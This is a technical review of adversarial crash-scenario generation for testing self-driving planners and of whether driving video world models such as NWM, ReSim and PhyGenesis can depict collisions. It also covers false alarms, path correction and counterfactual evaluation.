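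*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, applies a test close to the physical standard. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to one side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres clear ahead. At 15 metres per second that distance is 18.8 metres, so the collision with the van at 20 metres counts as avoidable. The formula allows no reaction time. The test also counts moments before the van moved, when the lane was still clear. The paper describes the resulting rate of avoidable collisions as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

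### How far a solution search answers the objection

Rempe and colleagues responded by searching for a way to avoid each collision. After STRIVE finds a collision, a second optimisation adjusts the ego vehicle's latent code to look for a likely path that hits nothing. It also adjusts the other vehicles' codes, but only to keep them on the paths that led to the collision. If the search fails, they discard the scenario. The search succeeded in 86.8% of the collisions with the rule-based planner and 82.4% of those with a planner that replayed the human's drive.

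This removes cases in which several cars box in the ego vehicle and leave it no escape route. But the search uses the attacker's future positions for the whole six seconds, so the path it finds can be based on a threat that isn't visible yet.

In the van example, the ego vehicle could have started to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, two seconds before the van moved. By the time the van stopped in front of it, the ego vehicle would be travelling at 11 metres per second and would be 4 metres farther back, with a gap of 24 metres. Even with a full second's reaction time, it would need only 19.6 metres to stop. The search could accept this as a solution, and a traffic model would rate such mild braking as normal. Yet braking like that on a clear road is the kind of non-expert behaviour that developers try to remove from a planner. A successful search therefore proves that a safe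 path existed, but not that the planner should have taken it. If the search fails, a safe path may still exist, because an optimiser can miss it.

The other methods have their own versions of this check. Wang and colleagues rejected any attacker path that would hit the ego vehicle on the human's recorded route, so that route always remains a solution. Following it requires no advance knowledge of the attack, since the human drove it without seeing one. But a planner could also pass by copying the human and ignoring the attacker. Hanselmann and colleagues had a rule-based driver with access to the true positions of all vehicles attempt each scenario, and it failed in about 20% of them.

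A better standard is a driver who sees the danger when the planner does. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the "careful and competent" driver described in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. They replayed each collision with the attacker's path unchanged and a model of this driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. The driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, the driver would need about 33 metres to stop, including the time the brakes take to build up. This driver would therefore hit the van too, and the test wouldn't count against the planner.

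| Method | Collisions the reference driver avoids | Time the attacker spends beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Interception baseline, loosely based on CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

CARS, Xiao and colleagues' own method, trains the attacker to close in steadily and stay close before the impact, which gives a competent driver time to respond. SafeSim produces the attacker's path with a diffusion model, a type of generative network, and its figure comes from only about 29 collisions. The interception baseline lacks CAT's motion predictor, so its result is weak evidence of how CAT performs.

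The 7.3% here is far below the 82–87% from STRIVE's own solution search, but the two checks are strict in different ways. The reference driver can't steer, and it brakes only for a slower vehicle that is ahead and moving sideways towards it, so it does nothing about a car approaching from behind. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds. The choice of reference driver also matters, since CARS scores 79.7% and 97.1% under two alternative driver models. The share of STRIVE's collisions that a planner should have prevented probably lies between the results of the two checks. That range is too wide to treat STRIVE's collision rate as a failure rate.

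### Fault and plausibility

Who caused a collision doesn't determine whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. If the van cuts in and stops 40 metres ahead instead of 20, its driver is still to blame, but a car that needs 31 metres to stop should stop in time, and a planner that doesn't has failed the test. An ego vehicle that drives steadily and gets hit from behind, by contrast, may have had no way to avoid the collision. In STRIVE's results, collisions from behind were the type most often without a solution, and Rempe and colleagues attribute many of them to a negligent following driver.

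Assigning fault sometimes requires examining the seconds before the impact. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, P3 changed lanes to avoid a reversing bus, and a vehicle then hit it from behind. A rule that excuses every rear impact would find P3 not at fault, although its lane change put it in the other vehicle's path.

Plausibility is harder to judge, because a path can obey physics and still be absurd. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a version of the search that used only the bicycle model. With the traffic model, the attackers' average acceleration fell from 2.00 to 0.98 metres per second squared, and the share that ran into areas where cars can't drive fell from 16.5% to 10.8%. That 10.8% is still high for vehicles meant to resemble normal traffic. Xiao and colleagues' limits on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and cornering rule out violent movements,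 but a driver who steers smoothly into a neighbouring car would stay within all of them.

Traffic models don't fully solve this either. A model trained on crash-free recordings gives every crash a low probability, whether the cause is a common mistake, such as failing to check a blind spot, or something no driver does. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of KING's scenarios wouldn't occur often in daily traffic, so a collision rate under attack doesn't estimate risk on the road.

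### Showing the attacker to the cameras

AdvSim could edit lidar data in 2021, but planners that rely on cameras need images of the vehicle's altered motion. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates these as video. A diffusion model trained on real driving proposes paths for a randomly chosen vehicle. Software simulates and scores the paths, adds noise to the best ones, and repeats this for several rounds. It rewards close encounters without contact and discards the scene if the human driver's recorded path is no longer safe. A video model then renders the result for six cameras around the car.

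Xu and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners on the original recordings, on re-rendered versions of the same scenes and on attacked versions. The average collision rates were 0.26%, 0.37% and 7.05% respectively for the planner VAD, and 0.29%, 0.32% and 3.95% for UniAD. Rendering alone made little difference, so the attacker's behaviour must account for most of the increase.

*SafeMVDrive* (2025) also produces multi-camera video, but it first creates a collision and then computes an evasive path for the ego vehicle. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the video models behind both methods were trained only on normal driving and can't depict an impact. This matters little while the planner is still choosing a response, because it only needs video of the approach. STRIVE's paths can also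 serve as controls for video models, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* applied them to 158 recorded scenes.

In November 2026, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskStage*, replaced the video model with Gaussian splatting. A network predicts the Gaussians directly from the images in 22 seconds, instead of the 20 minutes or so that fitting them to each scene takes. Software then inserts a 3D model of a car and renders both together. Xie and colleagues compared the cost and the results on 150 scenes:

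| Method | Time per valid scenario | Scenes with a valid scenario | Attackers with peak acceleration above 9.43 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1,247 s | 55% | 41.9% |
| SafeMVDrive | 1,487 s | 21% | 2.4% |
| RiskStage | 112 s | 79% | 3.3% |

The acceleration limit comes from braking tests on real tyres, so roughly two in five of Challenger's attackers manoeuvred in ways close to or beyond what a car can do, which makes its high collision rates look less impressive.

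RiskStage also checks for an escape during the search, not only at the end. It tries combinations of braking, accelerating and moving sideways, and an escape counts only if it begins after the attacker has appeared and before the collision. This removes much of the hindsight in STRIVE's check, although RiskStage still uses the attacker's future path to choose the escape. The check reduced the share of conflicts with no known escape from 15.0% to 1.0%, or from about 16 conflicts to 1, and the search still found almost as many conflicts.

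Three planners collided within three seconds in 19.1–21.4% of cases on RiskStage's test set, compared with 1.7–2.2% on the original scenes. Training on the attacked scenes produced only a 9–12% relative reduction in the test-set collision rates, to about 17–20%. In closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, the planners did best when attacked scenes made up a quarter or half of the training data. UniAD's score rose from 0.331 to 0.413 when they made up a quarter, but the test had only ten scenarios.

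The remaining traffic in RiskStage replays its recorded motion. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for the attacker, the car behind may drive straight into it, and the software will then reject a response that would have worked on a real road. In *CCFM* (2026), one vehicle must produce a chosen type of collision, such as a side impact, while all the others react to what happens around them, so a following car can brake when the ego vehicle does.

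## Testing whether a video simulator can show the crash

If a planner drives into a parked van, the simulator has to show the impact, or the test will count the drive as safe. Game engines and Gaussian splatting store the van's position, so software can check whether the two vehicles overlap. A driving world model usually generates only video, so engineers have to judge the outcome from the video.

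### How an ego path becomes a video

Most of these models are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a compressed version of a real driving video, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over 30 to 50 steps. One or more recent camera images set the appearance of the scene, and the ego vehicle's path determines how the camera should move.

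*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* introduces the neutral world model (NWM), which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison adapted from a general-purpose video generator. NWM takes one front-camera image and four points on the ego vehicle's path, about 0.8 seconds apart, and generates 25 frames covering about four seconds. It converts each coordinate into 128 sine and cosine values, which help the network distinguish both small and large differences in position. It then adds the result to a numerical summary of the image and uses the combined signal as it removes noise to generate the frames.

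NWM can also take boxes that mark where other road users will be in each frame. The boxes make the task much easier because they prescribe the collision. When the researchers used attackers' paths from STRIVE, vehicles in the video moved about 96 centimetres sideways for each metre prescribed, and pedestrians moved about 84. In an outcome test, the model gets no boxes and must predict other road users' movements from the image.

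### Why the model invents a safe ending

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and a van has stopped 15 metres ahead. In the training recordings, a driver in this position brakes, but engineers request a path that continues at the same speed for 40 metres. Such a path almost always occurs with a clear road in the recordings, so the model has to combine an image and a path that never appeared together in training. It can generate a video in which the van drives away, or one in which the ego vehicle stops despite the requested path. Both outcomes resemble the ordinary traffic in the training data, which contains nothing like the crash.

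The usual training loss makes this worse because it averages the error over the whole picture, and the vehicle that matters may be small. NWM's compressed frames have 64 × 40 = 2,560 cells, and a car that takes up 64 × 40 pixels of the full image covers only 40 cells (1.6%). A model that gets the road, sky and buildings right can have a low loss even if the car moves wrongly. NWM's training loss therefore gives extra weight to the cells that contain other road users.

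The researchers also trained the simulator on crashes. About half of the training clips came from nuScenes, a public collection of ordinary city driving, and half from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. After they repeated clips that included turns to balance the data, 41% of the training samples showed a crash.

### One hundred real accidents

The researchers then tested NWM and two earlier world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 accidents from MM-AU that NWM had not trained on, all involving the car with the dashcam. For each accident, each model received a single image and the path the car had taken, and generated one video. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a collision.

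| Test | Vista | GEM | NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents shown, starting 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in 50 safe MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions in 100 nuScenes clips | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

With 100 accidents, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–16% for Vista and 78–92% for NWM, so chance can't explain the difference. Vista and GEM missed about nine in ten crashes even when the video started half a second before impact, which left little to predict. They did worse when it started earlier, up to two seconds before impact.

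The researchers sorted the missing crashes at this shortest interval into four types:

- **The ego vehicle leaves its path.** It slows down or stops, although the path it received continues into the collision. This was the most common type for both models.
- **The gap stops closing.** The other vehicle moves at the same speed as the ego vehicle, or the whole scene freezes or breaks down.
- **The other road user gets out of the way.** In one rear-end collision, GEM had the car ahead accelerate away.
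- **The other road user disappears.** In a side collision, Vista made the crossing van fade out of the picture.

The first two types, which need different checks, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. Engineers can detect a departure from the path by estimating the camera's motion from the video and comparing it with the requested path. A video can pass that check even if the gap to the other vehicle stays frozen or the van is missing, so engineers also have to track the other vehicle.

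### What the accident test leaves open

The recorded path may have revealed some of the crashes to the model. The four path points that NWM receives lie roughly 0.8 to 3.3 seconds after the start of the video, so when the video starts half a second before impact, all four come after the crash. A car that has just hit something often stops abruptly or is knocked sideways, and a model trained on accidents could learn to recognise a crash from that motion. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens the clue but may not remove it. A planner's proposed path contains no such clue, because it assumes the car won't crash.

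NWM had been trained on both crashes and safe clips from MM-AU, while the researchers used Vista and GEM as released. Some of NWM's advantage could therefore come from training on dashcam footage in general rather than on crashes. Testing a version of NWM trained only on the safe MM-AU clips would have separated the two effects.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that crashes in the training data matter. For a given image and path, the video depends entirely on the random noise it starts from. The method adjusts that noise (921,600 numbers for Vista) until a second network classifies the video as matching a description such as "a collision occurs". A penalty keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, to avoid implausible videos. The method was applied to the original Vista and to a version trained further on driving data that included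 real collisions. Even with adjusted noise, the original couldn't produce collisions, and its videos matched the description less well than videos the further-trained version made from unadjusted noise. Unlucky noise therefore doesn't fully explain Vista's failure to show crashes.

A model that can show crashes can still miss one by chance. If a car ahead may or may not brake, one generated video shows only one of those outcomes. NWM's 86% comes from a single video per accident, so some of the misses might have become collisions on a second attempt. Seo and colleagues' search finds dangerous outcomes more efficiently than repeated sampling, but it takes about half an hour per driving scene and can find only outcomes that the model has learned to produce.

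### How much a false collision matters

NWM showed a crash on four of the 50 safe clips from MM-AU (8%). These clips look like the accident footage, so NWM would have shown many more crashes if it had simply learned that dashcam video leads to crashes. Vista and GEM each showed a crash on one clip, so the difference between the models could be chance.

A false collision rate of 8% matters more when fewer of the tested paths are dangerous. Suppose engineers test 1,000 paths and half end in a crash. At the rates in the table, NWM would show 430 of the 500 crashes and 40 false ones, so 91% of the collisions in its videos would be real. If only ten paths end in a crash, it would show about nine real collisions and 79 false ones. A simulator that works well on deliberately unsafe paths could therefore produce mostly false alarms when engineers use it to check a competent planner.

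### Choosing between two paths

Showing a crash is useful to a planner only if it leads to a better choice of path. The NWM researchers took 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, disagreed. In each scene, one planner's path scored above 0.9 out of 1 and the other's below 0.2, and each planner was right in half of the scenes. NWM generated a video for each path, and software scored the videos with

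R = S × (5 TTC + 5 P + 2 C) / 12

TTC measures how long the car keeps at least a metre from other road users, P rewards suitable progress, and C rewards comfort. S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. Otherwise it is 0.5 × t/4, where t is the number of seconds before something first comes that close, so if this happens after two seconds, the whole score falls to a quarter. An object detector finds the other road users in the video, and the software uses the point where each one touches the ground to estimate its distance.

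The paths chosen with NWM's videos had an average NAVSIM score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista's videos and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. The worse paths scored somewhere between 0 and 0.2, so NWM must have led to the right choice in roughly 77–82% of scenes and Vista in 58–66%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

*BranchDrive* (2026) points out that a wrong choice can come from the generated video, the reward or the comparison between actions. Its dataset can help separate these causes, because a simulator runs each alternative action from the same starting situation and records what happens. If engineers scored those recordings with the software they use for the generated videos, any remaining errors would not come from the video model.

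### Six trials with a pedestrian dummy

The researchers also drove an electric van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which someone pulled across the road. They ran six trials at low speed, in dry and snowy conditions, with the dummy starting in front of a parked vehicle or hidden behind it. They picked ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the safety driver was responding. At each moment, they used the model's videos to help choose between continuing and braking, and counted the driver's action as correct.

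| Stage | Vista | NWM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30 moments) | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (30 moments) | 30% | 100% |

NWM's three errors all came at the last moment before the crossing, when it selected braking slightly early. Vista selected continuing towards the dummy in 21 of the 30 moments when the driver was braking. In the published example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance even though the van was meant to be moving forward. Continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's video, while continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with NWM's.

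These trials avoid the problem with the accident paths, since neither option contained the aftermath of an impact. But the test was small, with 60 moments from only six approaches, all involving the same type of conflict and a van moving at about 2–4 metres per second. NWM's developers made the choices afterwards from recorded images, so the model never controlled the van. It would have been too slow to do so, because it takes 23 seconds to generate one video.

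*SAFER* takes a faster approach that doesn't generate video. Its world model predicts a compressed description of the scene and a collision risk, and its developers trained the risk estimate not to rise when the car brakes harder. The planner scores possible manoeuvres in real time on one graphics processor. This is enough for choosing an action, but an engineer investigating why the model predicts a crash has no images to inspect.

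### ReSim and the value of simulated mistakes

*ReSim* takes the missing crashes from CARLA instead of real accidents. It combines about 4 million clips of online driving video with 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips contain hazardous driving, which amounts to roughly 1% of the collection.

Each hazardous clip starts with a competent automatic driver controlling the car for one second. Software then takes over for four seconds and makes the car turn, change lanes abruptly or tailgate, with randomly chosen steering angles and speeds. For tailgating, the software disables the brakes and applies full throttle to cause a rear-end collision.

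The developers also changed the training in several ways. The most relevant to crashes is an extra loss that compares how the video changes over time:

L = Σⱼ Σᵢ (1/s) ‖(dᵢ₊ⱼ − dᵢ) − (xᵢ₊ⱼ − xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is frame i of the real video in compressed form, dᵢ is the model's version, j runs from 1 to 4 frames, and s adjusts for the usual amount of change over that interval. Suppose the real gap to a van shrinks from 6 metres to 2, while the generated gap stays at 6. Each generated frame may look realistic, but this loss penalises the incorrect motion.

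The developers also drew two-thirds of the training examples, rather than half, from the upper half of the noise range. When a training video contains little noise, the network can repair a frame by averaging the frames around it, which teaches it little about motion.

They also hid the ego path in half of the NAVSIM examples so that the model would learn to predict ordinary driving without instructions. They never hid it in the CARLA examples. The preceding images don't show why a car suddenly swerves off the road, and a model trained on such clips without the path might start to produce swerves unprompted.

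A separate network, Video2Reward, scores each finished video. The developers trained it on 35,000 CARLA clips to predict CARLA's penalties for collisions, road departures, traffic light violations and driving too slowly. At test time, it scores ReSim's videos of real streets. To help it transfer from CARLA to real scenes, it uses a general-purpose image network whose weights stay fixed during training.

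### What the simulated clips contributed

The developers trained another version of ReSim without CARLA clips. They tested how well both versions followed a requested path on 540 samples of real driving from Waymo's public dataset, which neither version had trained on. Another network estimated the ego path from each generated video, and the developers measured how far this estimate was from the requested path. The average error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The error was 0.58 for real videos, so much of the remaining error comes from the network that estimates the path.

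Those paths all came from safe human driving, so the result shows that simulated mistakes helped the model follow ordinary paths, but not that it depicts crashes correctly. For unsafe paths, the developers asked 15 people to compare videos from ReSim, ReSim trained without CARLA clips, and Vista. ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path, but the developers didn't count how many of the expected collisions appeared.

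A second experiment used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners succeeded and the other failed. The planners were LTF and Transfuser, a related design that also uses lidar.

| How the path was chosen | Average NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Vista's own reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two planners' paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
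| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

The two planners' scores add up to 94.9, and the better paths account for 94.2 of that, so the worse paths scored less than 1 on average. ReSim therefore led to the right choice in about 79% of scenes, compared with 74% without the simulated clips. The difference of about 14 scenes is in the expected direction but small enough that chance could have contributed. Video2Reward had learned from CARLA's crashes in both cases, so the experiment measures only the clips' effect on the video model.

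Averaging the two paths, which requires no video, did nearly as well as ReSim without simulated clips. ReSim also still makes physical errors. In one published example, the car passes through a parapet, the kind of mistake an outcome test should catch.

### PhyGenesis and paths that no car could follow

A planner that fails to detect a van may plot a path straight through it. No real video could show a car following that path. If a world model generates a video of it anyway, the vehicles may merge into each other. Zhou and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the carmaker Xiaomi, designed PhyGenesis to correct such a path before generating the video.

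The first step is to record crashes in CARLA. A car drives normally for two seconds, then software changes its target speed, shifts its route sideways, or does both. Target speeds range from 0 to 30 metres per second, and route offsets range from 200 metres left to 200 metres right. The offset grows gradually along a cosine curve, and the largest offsets soon take a car off almost any road. Recording continues for four seconds after a collision or road departure.

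The software perturbed the ego vehicle in half of the recordings and a nearby vehicle in the other half, producing about 31 hours of driving. Zhou and colleagues used CARLA's collision sensors and map to select 9.7 hours around the physical events, then combined them with 4.6 hours of real driving from nuScenes. During training they drew roughly equal numbers of simulated and real clips. The recordings include the positions of the other vehicles and views from six cameras covering all directions, whereas ReSim has a single front view.

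The correction module receives the camera images, a map and the planned positions of the vehicles. It returns a full motion for each vehicle, including its height, pitch and roll, because a car that hits a kerb or another vehicle doesn't stay flat on the road. To train the module, Zhou and colleagues took recorded collisions and replaced only the motion after the impact with a straight continuation at the previous speed, so the vehicles passed through each other. The module learned to turn this altered version back into the recorded one.

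Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass. The impossible path runs straight through the stationary car and puts the moving car 10 metres farther on after one second. If the two cars lock together, they would move off at 5 metres per second, and tyre friction would slow them further. An ordinary output layer tended to smooth this sudden drop in speed into gradual braking, so the designers added a layer that treats each moment separately.

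The corrected paths were closer to the recorded ones. The average error fell from 1.78 to 0.65 for clips where the ego vehicle was perturbed, and from 1.05 to 0.86 for clips where another vehicle was perturbed instead. The error combines position and rotation, so it isn't a distance in metres.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time and compared the videos. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better. Here the reference videos were CARLA clips that another network had restyled to look like nuScenes. "Preferred" is the share of votes from human viewers.

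| Version | Ego vehicle perturbed: FVD / preferred | Other vehicle perturbed: FVD / preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PhyGenesis | 72.5 / 55% | 77.8 / 57% |
| Without path correction | 116.5 / 19% | 89.3 / 28% |
| Video generator trained without CARLA clips | 82.4 / 27% | 89.8 / 15% |

Path correction mattered most when the ego vehicle, rather than another vehicle, was driving abnormally. The CARLA clips helped in both cases but made little difference on ordinary nuScenes driving. The human votes are only a rough indication because each comparison used videos from only five scenes.

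Older models also hadn't learned what a crash looks like, so correcting impossible paths wasn't enough. When Zhou and colleagues gave DiST-4D, a world model trained on normal driving, the true paths from collisions where the ego vehicle was perturbed, its FVD was still 133.1, compared with 57.0 for PhyGenesis.

These results don't measure how often PhyGenesis shows a crash when one should happen, or how often it adds a crash that shouldn't. FVD measures overall resemblance to real video, and a video of a car narrowly missing a van can look as realistic as one of the car hitting it. Testers would need to repeat the accident test and the test on safe clips with PhyGenesis before using it to judge a planner.

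### Correcting the path without hiding the mistake

Path correction can also hide a planner's mistake from testers. Suppose a planner proposes a path that clips a parked van by 20 centimetres. If the correction module leaves the path alone until the vehicles touch and then calculates how they rebound, the video shows the mistake. If it moves the path 25 centimetres away from the van beforehand, the video still obeys the laws of physics, but it shows a near miss and the planner passes.

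In PhyGenesis's training data, the motion before impact is the same in the input and the target, which encourages the module to leave that part unchanged. But the module rewrites the whole path, and nothing in its design forces the early part to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues report only the average error over complete clips, which could hide a small shift just before contact. In one published example, the module correctly changes a path that passes through a guardrail into a collision with the guardrail followed by a stop.

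Some changes before contact are legitimate, such as those that NAVSIM's controller makes to keep a path drivable. That controller uses only the path and the car's own motion, so it can't steer around the van, unlike a correction module that receives the positions of other vehicles.

Testers can guard against this by applying the vehicle model first and recording when the simulated car first touches something. They should take the collision label from that path and let the correction module change only what comes after contact. If the module can't be restricted, they can compare its output with the original up to the moment of contact and discard any video in which the difference would change the result. This comparison would also catch the most common failure of Vista and GEM, in which the ego vehicle stopped before crashing even though its path led to a collision.

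### Real accidents and simulated failures as training material

Real accident videos show damage, camera shake and behaviour of other drivers that a simulator can only approximate. But nobody measured the dashcam car's path, so for MM-AU, software had to estimate the camera's properties, the distance to each part of the scene and then the car's motion from the video alone. If it overestimates every distance by 10%, a 20-metre path becomes 22 metres, and the model learns a slightly wrong connection between the path and the moment of impact. Zhou and colleagues also consider these videos unsuitable for training a simulator with several cameras, because they show a single view, often of poor quality.

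In CARLA, engineers know the path, the time of impact and the position of every vehicle. They can also run the same scene with and without the mistake, which they can't do with a real accident. But the images, physics and mistakes are artificial. For example, a car at full throttle with its brakes disabled crashes differently from one whose driver looked away for a second.

*RISE* (2026) uses a third kind of material, video generated from real NAVSIM and nuScenes images and a written description of an incident. It then estimates the ego path from each ten-second clip. The scenes look real and the incidents are easy to produce. However, the path does not determine what the video shows, and the crash is only as accurate as the generator. If the generator tends to avoid collisions or depict them wrongly, a model trained on its clips will learn the same errors.

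It is unclear from the published results whether real or simulated accidents are the better training material. NWM, trained on real accidents, led to the right choice in about four out of five scenes. ReSim did about as well with simulated ones, but the two were tested with different planners, scenes and scoring software, and only NWM's rate of missed crashes has been measured. For now, there is better evidence for training on real accidents when the simulator only needs to show that a collision happens. Simulated failures are more useful where the exact path or several cameras matter. A fair comparison would involve training one model on each kind of material and testing both on the same accidents and safe clips.

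### What Waymo says about its own world model

Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can choose the ego vehicle's driving inputs and send the vehicle along a route it never drove in the recording. According to Waymo, the video stays realistic and consistent even on routes too far from the original for Gaussian splatting to handle.

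A model that can generate plausible images of a street no camera recorded can also generate a safe ending where there should be a crash. It may also produce events that differ from the recording. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model given only the earlier images can leave out a car that later emerged from a side street.

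Waymo's examples of dangerous events mostly involve other people's driving, such as a reckless driver leaving the road or a truck facing the wrong way. In its example of a changed ego path, Waymo uses the model to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. For this check to work, the model would have to show a collision whenever the more confident path led to one. Waymo gives no figures for how often the model does so, or for how often it shows a collision that wouldn't have happened. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which may include more crashes than driving logs do, but Waymo doesn't say.

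## What a failure in a perturbed test shows

Suppose a planner starts half a metre to the right of the recorded path and clips a parked van. A tester might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the planner can make this mistake, that it would have hit the van if it had been driving on the day of the recording, or that it will hit parked vehicles at a certain rate on the road.

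| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can fail this way | A repeatable failure from a situation the car could get into, with images, physics and scoring that the tester has checked |
| It would have failed in this recorded episode | What other road users did after the planner's path left the recorded one, and how they would have responded to the difference |
| It will fail at this rate on the road | The probability of failure in each kind of situation, and how often the car meets each one |

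### Showing that a system can fail

One failure disproves the claim that a planner always avoids parked vans. The tester only needs to know that cars can end up half a metre off course, not how often they do. But the failure must come from the planner, not from a badly rendered image, an unavoidable conflict or a fault in the scoring software.

Repeating the test with slightly different offsets shows whether the failure is isolated. A planner that fails at 0.50 metres but passes at 0.45 and 0.55 may have hit a numerical quirk that would be hard to reproduce in a real car. Failures at every offset from 0.4 metres upwards point to a weakness that developers can look for and fix. If the failure also occurs in a second simulator, or on a test track with a foam van, the real car is more likely to have the same weakness.

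A search that finds no failure proves much less than a search that finds one. In at least 5% of scenes, the genetic algorithm that Wang and colleagues tried on the P3 planner missed a collision that their best search found.

### What would have happened in a recorded episode

After an incident, an investigator may want to know whether a different planner would have crashed. This is a *counterfactual* question, about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In an August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues argue that driving world models usually answer a different question.

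In the main example, the ego vehicle approaches a junction, and a red car then comes out of a side street. The investigator asks what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. A world model receives the new path and the images from before the red car appeared, and generates a video. Nothing in those images shows that a car is coming, so the model can produce a realistic video of an empty junction. This problem is separate from the lack of crashes in the training data, and a model trained on plenty of crashes would still have it.

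Let H be the history that both versions share, F⁺ the video recorded after it, a′ the new action and Y the video that follows. Let w stand for everything about the world that affects the outcome, including cars the camera hasn't seen yet. The usual prediction is

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

and the counterfactual prediction is

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Both formulas average over the possible worlds. The first weights each world by how likely it was before the red car appeared, and the second by how likely it is given the whole recording.

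Suppose a car comes out of the side street in 5% of scenes that look like this one, and accelerating then leads to a collision 80% of the time. The first formula gives a collision probability of 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. In this episode the car did come out, so the second gives 80%. The 4% would be the right figure for a planner deciding whether to accelerate, because the planner can't see the car either, but not for an investigation of what happened that day.

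The standard method for calculating a counterfactual, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the whole recording to work out what the world was like, including when the red car set off and how fast it was going.
2. **Action.** Replace the recorded ego path with the new one.
3. **Prediction.** Run the same world forward with the new path.

### Measuring what world models leave out

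Nobody can check a counterfactual against a real recording, because the car took only one path. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene. They built 186 cases from 72 starting set-ups and ran each case three times. The first run was the "recording", in which another vehicle did something unexpected. In the second, the ego vehicle sped up, slowed down or stopped while the other vehicle repeated its behaviour, which provided the correct outcome for comparison. The third used the new ego motion but left out the unexpected event. The runs shared 1.5 seconds of history, followed by one second to predict.

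They then measured whether a generated video was closer to the correct answer P or to the version without the event, U. Image networks rated the similarity s of the videos, and the score was

recovered fraction = (Δ + d) / 2d, where Δ = s(video, P) − s(video, U) and d = 1 − s(P, U)

A generated video scores 1 if it is identical to the correct answer (P) and 0 if it is identical to the version without the event (U). If P and U have a similarity of 0.90, then d is 0.10. A generated video with a similarity of 0.86 to P and 0.90 to U has a Δ of −0.04 and scores 0.30, so it mostly leaves the event out.

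The researchers tested Vista and a second world model, DrivingWorld, and built a simple method that gives either model the missing evidence. The method estimates the distance of every pixel in the later part of the recording, moves those pixels to where the camera would have seen them from the new path, and has the world model fill in the rest. Each cell in the table gives the score from history alone, then the score with the later evidence.

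| Event | Cases | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car emerges from a side street | 60 | 0.29 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| The vehicle ahead cuts in | 45 | 0.45 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.67 |
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 81 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| All | 186 | 0.38 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.67 |

Later evidence helped most in the side-street case, where the history contained no sign of the event. It helped least when the vehicle ahead braked. That vehicle was already in view, and it looks larger as the ego vehicle accelerates towards it, whether or not it brakes, so the score is less informative in that case.

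When the researchers used an image from half a second too early, the scores fell to about 0.4, close to those from history alone. An image from a different case with a similar event still scored 0.62–0.64, even though the rest of the picture was wrong. The recovered fraction therefore shows that a suitable vehicle appears, but not that it is in exactly the right place. A half-metre difference can determine whether there is a collision, and the researchers did not count collisions. Both models were trained on footage that looks different from CARLA's images, which may have lowered all the scores.

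A tester who has the recorded positions of the other vehicles often doesn't need a generated video. The tester can replay those positions and check whether the planner's path overlaps them, which also preserves the red car and gives the distance directly. Images are necessary only if the planner has to react to visual input along the new path.

### Several futures from one situation

*BranchDrive*, published in September 2026, reruns scenes on a larger scale. An automatic expert first drives a complete route in CARLA. Software finds a moment just before the expert responds to a hazard, then runs the route again twelve times. From that moment, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right for 2.5 seconds at one of three strengths, with a different combination each time. The expert then takes over again. Including the original drive, each situation has thirteen futures.

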